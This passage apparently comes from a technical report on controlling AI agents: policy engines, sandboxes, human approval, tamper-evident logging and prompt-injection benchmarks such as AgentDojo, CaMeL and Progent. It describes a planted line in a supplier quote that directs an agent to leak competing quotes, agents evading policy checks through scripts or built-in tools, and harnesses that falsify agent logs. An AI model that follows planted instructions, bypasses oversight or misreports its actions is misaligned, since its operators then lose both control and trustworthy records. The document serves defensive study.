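The asterisks allow any number of searches and then any number of quotes, and the dots put the steps in order. "Within_limit" is a small piece of code that compares the total with 6,000 euros. "Create_order" has no asterisk after it, so the agent may place only one order. This would stop it from buying the chairs twice, but also from buying twenty from each of two suppliers.

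A policy can also use information that the agent finds while working. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week, Sapien can require the recipient and amount to match an entry in the transaction history. When code cannot check something, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, Sapien can ask another language model a narrow yes-or-no question. This reintroduces some of a model's unreliability, but only for that check.

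Tiffany and colleagues intend Sapien to work without a person writing or auditing its policies, whereas South and colleagues rely on the user's review. Automatic translation saves the user a lot of reading, but an error may go unnoticed until the policy blocks an action it should allow or allows one it should block. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague prompt produces a broad policy. A prompt such as "Get us some decent chairs" gives the translating model no amount to enforce.

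The permissions needed for a prompt such as "complete the items on my to-do list" depend on a document that the agent has not yet opened. Sapien leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent fetches the list. This restricts the agent more than allowing everything from the start, but anyone who can edit the list may be able to influence what the agent is allowed to do.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

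Sapien's sequences are one way to make a decision depend on what the agent has already done. Kaptein and colleagues give a general definition, in which each policy j is a function:

πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

In this formula, A is the agent's identity, not the set of permissions above, and includes details such as its owner and purpose. Pᵢ is the path so far, a list of steps with their types, inputs and outputs. s\* is the proposed next action, and Σ holds facts shared across the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that s\* would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can recompute a decision later.

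Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns either 0 or 1. It can ban all emails to outsiders, but it cannot make that ban depend on whether the agent has already read a confidential quote.

Suppose the agent splits the chairs into two orders of 3,000 euros each. The total of 6,000 is within the employee's limit, but the company requires approval for purchases above 5,000.

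| Order | Check on each order | Check on the running total |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,000 ≤ 5,000, so it passes | 0 + 3,000 = 3,000, so it passes |
| Second | 3,000 ≤ 5,000, so it passes | 3,000 + 3,000 = 6,000, so it needs approval |

If y is the amount already ordered and x is the amount of the new order, the policy returns 1 when y + x > 5,000 and no one has approved the purchase. Otherwise it returns 0. The engine only has to store the running total, which it can update after each order instead of rereading the path.

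The company still has to decide which orders to add together. If it adds up orders within a task, the employee can avoid approval by starting a second task. If it adds up everything bought from a supplier in a day, an unrelated order for desks may delay the chairs.

The check is harder with two sub-agents. If both order at the same moment, each may read a running total of zero and pass. Zhou and Zhang propose checking the remaining amount and reserving part of it in one indivisible step. The first sub-agent would reserve 3,000 euros, and the second would find only 2,000 left. If the supplier's system then did not respond, the company would keep the reservation until it learned whether the order had gone through.

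Retries can also create duplicate orders. Ordinary software uses the same identifier each time it retries an order, so the supplier can recognise duplicates. After a timeout, however, an agent may change the quantity, split the order or switch to another tool, and the new request may not carry the original identifier.

Kaptein and colleagues describe a working policy engine from Kyvvu, a company Kaptein is affiliated with. The engine's shared record can lag slightly behind the agents' actions, so it may miss violations when many agents act at once. That may be acceptable for some rules, but a spending limit needs a total that is correct when the order is placed.

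Their formula for combining policies is also less precise than it looks:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Here v is meant to be the probability that an action violates at least one policy. If ten policies each return 0.1, v is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, which may be enough to block an action that no single policy would block. The calculation treats the policies as independent, although the same email may trigger several of them. Kyvvu's scores are also severity ratings rather than probabilities so far, because nobody has calibrated them against actual violation rates. Rules that return only 0 or 1 avoid these problems, and Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to be of this kind. They recommend that a new policy only record its decisions at first, before it is allowed to block anything.

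### Duties and exceptions in AgenticRei

Some rules permit an action but attach a duty to it. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, an agent may install software on a company computer, but someone must then notify the head of information security. AgenticRei calls such a duty an obligation. It registers the obligation with a deadline, adds it to the tool's result as an instruction to the agent, and alerts someone if the deadline passes.

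AgenticRei can guarantee that it creates the obligation, but the agent still has to fulfil it. If the chair company wanted the finance department to hear about every order above 5,000 euros, it would be safer for ordinary software to send the message.

A rule priority specifies which of two conflicting rules applies. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a payments agent that may not make high-value payments by itself. A second rule permits such a payment if the agent presents the treasury department's approval, and the company gives this second rule priority. The permission carries an obligation to file a report with the US financial crimes agency. AgenticRei also has dispensations, which waive an obligation in certain cases, such as payments to parties legally exempt from the report.

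To remedy authority creep, they put the payment threshold and the priorities in the written policy, so raising the agent's limit requires a recorded policy change.

Joshi and colleagues argue that engines such as Cedar cannot express most of this. They are right about obligations but slightly overstate the problem with exceptions, since the Cedar rule for the chair company already contains one, in the line that begins with "unless". However, Cedar has no way to name which of two separate rules takes priority, which could matter when different departments write them.

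More expressive rules also leave more room for mistakes. The payments example blocks anything that no rule permits, and its only rule permitting payments requires treasury approval. It would therefore block small unapproved payments too, although its stated purpose is to block only large ones.

In preliminary measurements, AgenticRei decided each request in under 10 milliseconds, including any lookup of obligations. At that speed, policy checks for a thousand-step task would take less than ten seconds in total, far less than the time normally spent waiting for the model. But Joshi and colleagues ran the test on a single machine, so checks would take longer if a company's policy server were elsewhere on the network.

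The prototype also simulates its credential checks. It looks for the issuer's name on a list of trusted issuers but doesn't verify a cryptographic signature, so a forged treasury approval with a trusted issuer's name would pass. Verifying signatures would take more time, but probably not enough to make the design impractical.

### Sandboxes and network allowlists

These checks work only if the agent cannot bypass them. An agent that can run code might write a script that contacts the supplier directly, and if the script runs as a single step, the policy engine may not detect the orders inside it. Kaptein and colleagues therefore regard limits on code execution as a practical requirement for high-risk agents.

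A sandbox is an environment in which a program can reach only certain files, other programs and network connections. The chair company could give each task a fresh sandbox with copies of the three quotes and nothing else from its file server. It should also keep the supplier's credential outside the sandbox, as Millstone and colleagues do with their backend credentials, so that a script that bypassed the policy engine would have no credential to use.

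Sandboxes work for browsers too. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser's web requests and links them to actions such as making a purchase. This is useful when an agent clicks through a supplier's website instead of using the supplier's API.

Surapani and colleagues caution that a sandbox may block a command that deletes every file but cannot check whether an email suits the user's task. If the user wanted forty chairs, the sandbox would still let through an email ordering four hundred.

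A network allowlist names the destinations that the agent's software may contact, and the sandbox or a gateway blocks the rest. The US agencies' incident practices recommend this restriction during training and testing. For the chair order, the list might include the model developer's servers, the three suppliers' portals and the company's mail server.

This would stop the agent from uploading the quotes to a stranger's website, but not from emailing them as the hidden line instructs, because the mail server is on the list and can forward a message to any address. The company therefore also needs either a rule at the mail server that limits the recipients, or a rule that blocks outgoing mail to anyone but a quote's sender once the agent has read that quote.

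### What the person approves

When the policy engine holds the order for 5,600 euros, someone at the company has to decide whether to release it. A button labelled "Allow this action?" gives that person little information. Surapani and colleagues want the approval request to show the operation, its destination and its exact contents, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced it, and the authority the agent is using. The person should be able to approve the action once, narrow it, edit it or refuse it.

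The screen could show the order for forty chairs at 5,600 euros, the supplier's name, the delivery address and the two limits. It could also show that the agent had read three quotes and emailed one outside address since the task began, which might reveal the leak.

The approval also has to apply to the right request. Millstone and colleagues set out what a held call requires:

- The software stores a complete copy of the call that nobody can change.
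- The decision arrives through a channel that the agent can neither read nor forge.
- Only an authorised person can make the decision.
- The call expires as a refusal if no decision arrives in time.
- The software carries out the stored call once.

Approval cannot override the data owner's prohibition. If the agent changes the quantity from forty to four hundred after the employee approves the call, it needs a new approval. The prototype that Millstone and colleagues released can hold a call but cannot resume it. They say that their employer, Redpanda, has a production system that can resume held calls, but they present no test results for it.

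An approval rule from Kaptein and colleagues blocks a high-risk agent from taking an external action unless a human approval appears earlier in the path. Read literally, the rule lets one approval unlock every later external action in the task. Once the employee approved the chairs, the agent could email the quotes to a stranger under the same approval. The rule should require an approval that matches the proposed action.

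Requiring a new approval for every call would be excessive. Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping calls that carry out a single decision and reusing an approval while its conditions still hold. For example, the employee could agree once to let the agent write to three named suppliers about chairs. Surapani and colleagues would add automatic checks, with narrow tokens and logging for low-risk reading, and keep human approval for actions such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. South and colleagues note that a system that misclassifies which requests need approval will either prompt people too often or let important actions through without approval.

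### Undoing an action

How a company can roll back an agent's action depends on how far the action has got. If the agent's order for chairs is still a draft, the company can delete it. Once the supplier has received the order, withdrawing the agent's token does not cancel it, so the company needs the supplier's cooperation. After delivery, the company may be able to return the chairs, paying for the transport itself.

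Software engineers handle such cases with an established method called a saga. It pairs each step with a compensating action, such as an order with a cancellation or a payment with a refund. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the steps already completed. This may not fully restore the original state, because the supplier may charge a cancellation fee or may already have turned away another customer.

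The software has to find out what happened before it cancels anything. After a timeout, the company doesn't know whether the supplier accepted the order. If the agent assumes the order failed and places it again, eighty chairs may arrive. Zhou and Zhang would have the software ask the supplier about the original request and treat the money as possibly spent until it gets an answer.

The company cannot take back an email containing the competing quotes, so the email needs a check before it is sent, even though sending it costs nothing and the chair order costs thousands of euros. The company can also make more actions reversible by giving the agent separate tools for drafting and sending orders. If the sending tool waited thirty minutes, the employee would have time to notice that the order was for four hundred chairs and delete the draft.

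## Keeping records of what agents do

If four hundred chairs arrive anyway, the supplier wants 56,000 euros and the company has to find out why. Each possible cause, from a typing mistake to a stolen password, leaves different evidence, but the company will have that evidence only if software recorded it while the agent was working.

### What a log entry should contain

An investigator needs to know which copy of the agent acted, for whom, what it asked for, which rule let the request through and what happened next. For the order of forty chairs, the entry might look like this:

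| Field | Entry | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:43:12 | The order of events |
| Trace and step | Trace c41, step 9 | Which task this belongs to |
| Parent step | Step 8, the model's reply proposing the order | What led to the order |
| Agent instance | procurement-agent/run-7f3, version 2.4 | Which copy to examine |
| Principal | employee-2041, through token-88c1 | Whose authority the agent used |
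| Proposed tool call | create_order: 40 office chairs, 5,600 euros, head office | What the model asked for |
| Policy decision | Held for approval, purchasing policy version 12 | Which rule applied that day |
| Human approval | employee-0317 at 10:43:05 | Who released the order |
| Call as sent | Same hash as the proposed call | Whether anything changed on the way |
| Result | Accepted, supplier's order number 77120 | Where to look in the supplier's records |

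The entry records the call both as the model proposed it and as the software sent it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) also separates the two. If the model proposed forty chairs and the supplier received an order for four hundred, the fault lies somewhere between the model and the supplier, but if the model itself proposed four hundred, the investigator will want to see what it had read. The paper's design therefore stores a hash of every source the agent used, so the company can check that the PDF in its files, including the white text, is the one the agent read.

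Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of the record because it varies between models and versions, it may contain private or proprietary material, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it. An investigator could therefore see that the model proposed four hundred chairs after reading a certain quote, but not the text it produced in between.

Fixed fields also make a log much easier to search. In tests on synthetic data, queries on the fields returned only relevant events. With plain text search, about one result in 77 was relevant in searches for policy checks, and one in 13 in searches for delegations. Plain text search is a weak baseline, but the gap is large.

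AIMS, the IETF draft on agent identity, requires a less detailed record. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) submitted the draft as *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, and an IETF working group had adopted it by September. The July text, IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), requires records of the agent's identity, the user it acts for, the tool, the requested action and decision, the time, a correlation ID, any risk assessment behind the decision, and any withdrawal of access. It omits the result and the policy version, as well as the arguments that Zhao found missing.

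A log should record which version of the rules applied to each decision, because rules change. If a company lowers its approval threshold from 10,000 euros to 5,000 on Tuesday, Monday's unapproved order for 5,600 euros will look like a violation when checked against the new rule. AgenticRei, the policy engine of Joshi and colleagues, stores a hash of the rules in force with each decision. It records the names of the facts it used but not their values, so an auditor can tell that the engine checked an order's total but not what the total was. This protects confidential data, but nobody can repeat the decision from the log alone.

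### Traces and spans

Many monitoring products use formats from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation with a start, an end, some details and the ID of the operation that contains it. Software can follow these IDs to assemble the spans into a trace. The chair order might produce this one:

```
invoke_agent procurement-agent        10:38:02 – 10:43:14
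├─ execute_tool search_suppliers      10:38:09 – 10:38:11
├─ execute_tool read_quote (3 times)  10:39:20 – 10:39:31
├─ invoke_agent price-comparison      10:40:05 – 10:41:48
│  └─ chat example-model              10:40:06 – 10:41:47
├─ chat example-model                 10:41:52 – 10:42:00
└─ execute_tool create_order          10:42:01 – 10:43:14
```

An engineer can see that the order took over a minute, most of it spent waiting for approval. The tree doesn't show which quote led to the order, because a span's parent is the operation that contains it, which may not be its cause. The company would have to record the link between the quote and the order separately.

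OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* give standard names to model calls, agent operations and MCP traffic, so that products from different vendors can read each other's spans. The conventions, which OpenTelemetry has moved to their own repository, still have the status "Development". TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure, advises companies that adopt them to keep track of the version. If a field's name changes in March, a search under the new name will miss records from February unless someone converts them.

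A default installation may also record too little. Greptime (2026), which sells a database for monitoring data, notes that the OpenTelemetry library for OpenAI's models captures prompts and replies only if a developer switches this on. Otherwise, the trace would show that the model answered in eight seconds, but not that its input contained a planted line. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is enough for finding slow software, but it could leave out the disputed order.

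### Following a task into another company

To join the records of several programs, each program has to pass the trace's ID to the next. Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines a short header for this purpose that travels with each web request. With simplified IDs, it would work like this:

1. The procurement agent starts trace c41 and passes that ID to its ordering sub-agent, along with the ID of its own span, a1.
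2. The sub-agent records its work as span b2 with parent a1. It sends the order to the supplier with c41 and b2 in the header.
3. The supplier records its processing as span d3 with parent b2.

Anyone with both companies' records can now follow the order from the employee's instruction to the warehouse. However, the supplier may ignore the header and start its own trace, because the header is unsigned and a customer could put any ID in it. As a simple fallback, each company can store the other's reference, so the chair company keeps order number 77120 and the supplier keeps c41.

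A shared ID shows that two events belong to the same task, but not who gave whom authority. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing audit systems often capture isolated events without consistently representing delegation or what the user wanted. Their draft would send audit information alongside web requests, in formats that allow cryptographic protection, and would rely on OAuth and its extensions for authority and delegation. It is an individual submission to the IETF and was due to expire on 19 November 2026 unless renewed.

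Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that when one agent sends a request to another, the second agent's log entry should include a hash of the request as the first agent logged it. If a chair company's agent sent a supplier's agent the request "order four hundred", the company couldn't later change its log to "order forty" undetected, because the changed entry would no longer match the hash in the supplier's log.

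How much of this a company can require depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems run by one organisation, shared systems with agreed rules, and open environments without a central authority. The chair company can make its own sub-agents use one log format, and a marketplace could require trace IDs from all its traders. A supplier on the open web may keep no useful records. AIMS makes its minimum fields mandatory but only recommends that operators be able to reconstruct a task across several services.

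### Append-only logs and tamper-evident logs

An append-only log lets software add entries but not change or delete them. This stops the agent from editing its own history, but an administrator with access to the underlying files may still be able to edit it. Joshi and colleagues say AgenticRei's log is of this kind. A tamper-evident log lets someone else detect changes, but doesn't prevent them.

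The usual method is a hash chain:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous entry, ‖ joins the two, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Each hash therefore depends on every entry before it.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0. The rewritten log hides the mistaken order recorded in the original.

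| Entry | Original value | Original hash | Rewritten value | Rewritten hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Price per chair | 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 2. Chairs ordered | 400 | 7 × 140 + 400 = 1,380 → 380 | 40 | 7 × 140 + 40 = 1,020 → 020 |
| 3. Bill in euros | 56,000 | 7 × 380 + 56,000 = 58,660 → 660 | 5,600 | 7 × 20 + 5,600 = 5,740 → 740 |

If a manager changes only the 400 to 40, the stored hash for the second entry is still 380, while a fresh calculation gives 020. Anyone who checks the chain will notice. The manager can avoid this by changing the bill as well and recalculating every hash from the second entry onwards. The rewritten log then ends in 740 and passes every internal check. Only someone who wrote down 660 beforehand can tell it was changed. Signing the hashes doesn't help if the manager has the signing key.

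(The toy function would even let the manager change the bill by exactly 1,000 euros without affecting the hash. For SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a replacement entry with the same hash.)

Someone outside the company has to hold the latest hash in the log. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks agents' tool calls and keeps a hash-chained log of its decisions. The paper notes that a person with full access to the gateway's database could rewrite the entire log, and that this would be detectable only if someone else held the latest hash. A second server run by the same company doesn't solve the problem. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a log kept in the operator's own domain may show tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator.

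The simplest outside holder is the supplier, which could store the latest hash with each order confirmation. An auditor, a timestamping service or a public blockchain could also hold it. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that companies that have already agreed on an intermediary may find it cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. They favour a blockchain when the parties to a dispute have no agreed intermediary.

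Their prototype publishes one 32-byte hash for every 100 entries. They estimate from transactions on a test network that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 entries. The software computes each published hash with a Merkle tree, hashing the entries in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one hash remains. The company can then prove to the supplier that the chair order belongs to a batch of 100 by revealing only that order and about seven hashes, without showing the other 99 entries.

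An intruder who takes over the machine can still rewrite entries added since the last published hash and add false ones from then on. The blockchain also doesn't keep a copy of the log. If the company deletes its log, the published hash shows that a record once existed but not what was in it.

### Comparing the agent's account with someone else's

A hash chain can't detect an entry that was left out when the record was written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's harness falsify its record during the run. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never produced in another 14. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

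Logs can also lack entries without anyone being dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts it for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, its records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. If a procurement agent worked the same way, its log could show one order to an approved supplier and no sign that the model had first tried to place three. Such gaps seem to be the exception. Dai and colleagues found misleading records in 33 of 365 cases, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

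They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three keep an append-only log, but that same software writes it. The other 13 keep nothing of the kind. A language model checked the frameworks and had to cite the relevant lines of code. A second model from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave the remaining framework partial credit.

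Reading the record more carefully helps only a little. In 74 to 91 percent of runs, three language models correctly identified the fault the agent had been working on. But when Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records, two of the models detected only about half of the changes. The third detected 85 percent, but it also wrongly flagged 42 percent of the unaltered records. People did worse than all three models, catching 37 percent by majority vote.

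What does help is a second record from a system that the agent doesn't control. For the chairs, the supplier already has one.

| Agent's log | Supplier's log | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Order for 40 | Order for 40 | The records agree |
| Order for 40 | Order for 400 | Something changed the order on the way, or one record is wrong |
| Order for 40 | No order | The order never arrived, or one record is wrong |
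| No order | Order for 400 | The agent bypassed its log, the log lost the entry, or someone else used the account |

Zhao discusses a case like the one in the last row, in which an agent's signed log contains three emails but the mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. People also use that account, so Zhao would not attribute the fourth email to the agent or a person until another record shows who sent it. Zhao treats lost logs the same way, since an approval may have been given even if its record is missing.

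Zhao also shows that a claim such as "a person approved every order above 5,000 euros" is much easier to disprove than to confirm. One well-documented order above that amount with no logged approval disproves it, if the approval log is complete. To confirm it, the company needs evidence that no order is missing from the records, and the agent's own log can't provide that, however well it is protected. The proof assumes that the outside record is accurate.

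Dai and colleagues tested a second record by logging everything that passed between the harness and the model, along with the programs that ran and the files that changed. They compared this log with the harness's record to find entries that were missing from the harness's record or invented in it. In the cleanest test, where they fixed all the rules before any runs, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented entries raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records. On an earlier set, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but it flagged 37 of 115 untouched records until they added exemptions after seeing the data.

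The second record must also cover what happened outside the model. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the model saw the result, so the log of the model's traffic contained the same false result. The log of programs included the test's actual exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed. The chair company should also check orders against the supplier's confirmations, as well as against what the model received. The model developer's records can provide another check. Dai and colleagues retrieved the developer's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their own log exactly.

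These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, in which one sandbox could observe nearly everything. A purchasing agent's effects are spread across many companies' systems, and a supplier that wants to be paid isn't a neutral source of evidence about them. The company running the agent could also send every order through a gateway, but a gateway records only what passes through it. When Kodathala tested two agent runtimes with their built-in tools left on, the model used those tools and never contacted the gateway. Zhao recommends naming a second record-keeper for each kind of consequential action and routinely comparing the two records. A draft submitted to the IETF would have an independent party hold the evidence, so that checking it doesn't require the operator's cooperation.

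### Logging duties in the EU

Three articles of the AI Act cover logs from high-risk systems.

| Article | Who is responsible | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system's provider, usually its developer | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the logs under its control |
| 26 | The deployer | Keep the logs under its control |

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires both providers and deployers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. A July 2026 amendment postponed these duties, which now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act. The list includes ranking job applicants but not office purchasing, so the duties would probably not apply to the chair company's agent.

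Article 12 describes the purpose of the logs more than their contents. The logs should help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it performs in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, and the people who verified the result. It doesn't require a hash chain, a second record, or a shared ID connecting the provider's logs to the deployer's. The provider and deployer could each keep logs for six months and still be unable to join them, and a dispute over an unpaid bill can easily last longer than six months.

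The details are left to technical standards. According to Zhao, an international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final-draft stage in August 2026, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in late September. The postponement gives companies some time to design their logging to fit the finished standards.

### What NIST heard from incident responders

NIST's Internal Report 8621 summarises the agency's May 2026 workshop, which had more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov reports that participants doubted whether ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and logins would catch prompt injection or unauthorised actions by agents. For example, an instruction planted in a quote reaches the model through a permitted download and causes the agent to send a permitted email.

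Investigators also struggle to reproduce incidents, because an AI system may respond differently under similar conditions. The original record may therefore be the only evidence of what an agent did, whereas an engineer could rerun the paper-ordering script with the same stock figures and watch it make the same mistake.

Model providers, cloud companies or resellers may hold much of that evidence. Participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, commitments to preserve evidence and a duty to report incidents. The chair company would be much better off if it negotiated access to the developer's logs before the four hundred chairs arrived.

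One recommendation was to collect "reasoning-layer telemetry", information about an agent's activity that conventional security tools may miss. If this included the model's reasoning text, it would conflict with Bindschaedler and colleagues' decision to leave that text out.

NIST plans to study how logging should change and could then update SP 800-92, its guidance on managing logs, or publish separate resources. MeriTalk reports that the work would cover events in a model's life cycle, monitoring data, the origins of data, and forensic evidence. NIST is also considering separate incident-response guidance for cyberattacks on AI systems and for misuse or malfunction. A responder would need the log to tell which guidance applied, for example by checking whether an attacker planted a line or a malfunction garbled a number. NIST has set no deadlines, and the report gathers participants' views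 but does not measure how often investigations fail for lack of records.

### Storage, privacy and confidential data

Storage is the smaller problem. Agent Flight Recorder adds 512 bytes per event, or about half a megabyte for a thousand-step task. The prompts and documents take up more space, and keeping a second record adds to that. Dai and colleagues needed an outside log about 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, but theirs grew to 2.78 times the size of those records because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the sandbox kept each version.

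A complete log of the chair order would contain the employee's conversation with the agent, all three suppliers' quotes and anything private in the documents that the agent opened. A thief who got into the log would find in one place the quotes that the planted line was meant to steal, and could also use any working tokens stored there. A log entry should therefore give a token's number, not the token itself. According to MeriTalk, workshop participants saw a tension between keeping prompts and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them.

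One remedy is to record less. Zhao suggests that the second record contain only the fields needed to decide whether the agent broke a rule. To check the approval threshold, the company needs the supplier, the total and the approval, but not the text of any email. But someone has to choose the fields before knowing what will go wrong. A log designed to check spending limits would be little help in working out how the quotes leaked.

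Bindschaedler and colleagues instead encrypt the full contents of each entry with its own key and store them separately from the hash chain. An auditor investigating three orders gets three keys and can't read anything else. This works as long as the company cooperates and no court forces it to hand over the key for the whole batch, which anyone could use to derive the individual keys.

Deletion is harder to reconcile with a hash chain, because removing an entry breaks the chain. If a former employee asks the company to erase their data, Kodathala's gateway clears the encrypted contents but leaves the row in place, so the chain still passes verification. A remaining hash can sometimes reveal what the company erased. If it covers only an employee's name, anyone with the staff list can hash each name on it and look for a match. The software should add a random secret to the contents before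 hashing them, and delete the secret when it deletes the contents.

A company could also misuse this feature by erasing the entry for an order of four hundred chairs and citing privacy. The chain would still show that the agent did something at 10:42, but not what it ordered. The supplier's copy would then be very important, as would a rule that suspends deletion as soon as either side disputes a bill.

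## What experiments show about permission checks and human approval

The company would rather have blocked the order for four hundred chairs than use good records to help settle who pays for it. It also needs to know how many legitimate orders the same checks would block. A check that refused every order would stop every bad one, so a useful test has to measure both harm and completed work.

### How a test works

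*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that researchers still use and extend. It simulates an office, a workplace chat service, a travel agency and a bank. An agent receives tools and an ordinary task, such as paying a bill stored in a file. The researchers plant an instruction, such as one to send money to an attacker, in something the agent is likely to read.

When the agent finishes, one piece of code checks whether it paid the bill and another checks whether the attacker got the money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a planted instruction that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

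They paired every ordinary task with every attack in the same setting. The office has 40 tasks and 6 attacks, the chat service 21 and 5, the travel agency 20 and 7, and the bank 16 and 9:

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

AgentDojo reports three rates:

- **Completion without an attack:** the share of the 97 ordinary tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- **Completion under attack:** the share of the 629 cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
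- **Attack success:** the share of the 629 cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

The last two need not add up to 100 percent, because an agent can fail at both the user's task and the attacker's.

In 2024, every model tested on AgentDojo completed less than 66 percent of the tasks even without an attack. Weaker models were often harder to attack, partly because they could not carry out the attacker's instructions either. A simple defence, in which the model chose its tools before reading any outside data, cut attack success against GPT-4o to 7.5 percent. It would protect the procurement agent less, because that agent's everyday tools are enough to leak the quotes. In 17 percent of AgentDojo's cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack.

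Those models are now obsolete, but researchers still use AgentDojo. *AgentCap* (2026) runs a version with the same 97 tasks and 949 attacked cases on GPT-5.4 as well as GPT-4o. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training models to resist planted instructions, reports the benchmark's three rates.

Newer benchmarks have less predictable tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) has 60 tasks and 560 test cases with attacks, covering online shopping, daily life and the programming site GitHub. The agent often has to work out its next step from what it has just read. *AutoDojo* (2026) sorted these tasks by how much the user's request leaves open, and counted only 18 of the 60 as fully specified. The chair order would not count as fully specified, because the employee never named a supplier.

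### CaMeL and the separation of instructions from data

Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. It doesn't try to recognise planted instructions, and instead limits what they can affect. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes its two language models. A privileged model plans the task without reading untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text and converts it into structured data. For the chairs, it would work roughly like this:

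1. The privileged model reads the employee's instruction and writes a short program: fetch the quotes, extract each price, pick the lowest one within 6,000 euros, and place the order.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program, fetches the quotes and asks the quarantined model for each price.
3. The quarantined model returns 5,600 for one of them. The interpreter labels this number with its source.
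4. Before sending the order, the interpreter checks the labels on its contents against the company's policies.

The hidden request for the competing quotes reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send email. If the employee also wanted a confirmation sent to the address in the quote, the program would be sound, but an attacker might have written the address. The labels show where the other suppliers' prices came from, so a policy could block those prices from going to that address and still allow the confirmation.

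A supplier could still plant a line that makes the quarantined model report a price of 4,000 euros. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this weakness of isolation in 2024, giving the example of a hotel listing that causes an agent to recommend the hotel.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policies off and on. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent running on the model MiMo-v2.5. With them on, every attack failed, but task completion fell sharply. The paper favours another design, which it reports is nearly as secure and avoids this loss.

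It also examines the two attacks counted as successful in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the agent made a payment because a document directed it to, a case that CaMeL's threat model excludes. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews, and AgentDojo's code wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack. The payment is the more serious problem. A user who tells an agent to follow a document's instructions lets the document's author choose what the agent does, and software cannot easily tell which of those instructions the user would have wanted.

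CaMeL did much worse on AgentDyn. *AutoDojo* reports that for every model tested, it scored zero on attack success but also zero on task completion, even when there was no attack.

The zeros may be due to missing policies as much as to bad design. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each setting, and *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) excluded it from another benchmark for a similar reason. A company that runs one procurement agent for years might find such policies worth writing. They would be much harder to write for a general assistant, whose next task could be almost anything.

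Another limit, identified in *CaMeLoT*, is that CaMeL's policies check individual steps, so they have no natural way to require that something eventually happens, such as a message to the finance department after every large order.

### Progent and rules that change during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to prepare the controls, but lets the model revise them as the agent works. For the chair order, the first rules might allow the agent only to search for suppliers and read quotes. Once the agent had chosen an offer, the model could propose a rule allowing one order from that supplier. Ordinary software enforces the current rules and checks mathematically whether a proposed change would allow any new calls. If it would, the change needs approval.

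Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent when GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the rules. In the same setup, the rate on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has ten kinds of agent, fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Task completion stayed about the same on both benchmarks. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 6.8 to 0.5 percent.

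In these tests, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by having the software approve every expansion of the rules. This makes the low rates more impressive, but the approval step provided no protection, so the results depended on GPT-4o not writing a bad rule after reading a planted instruction. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that such instructions could lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its restrictions.

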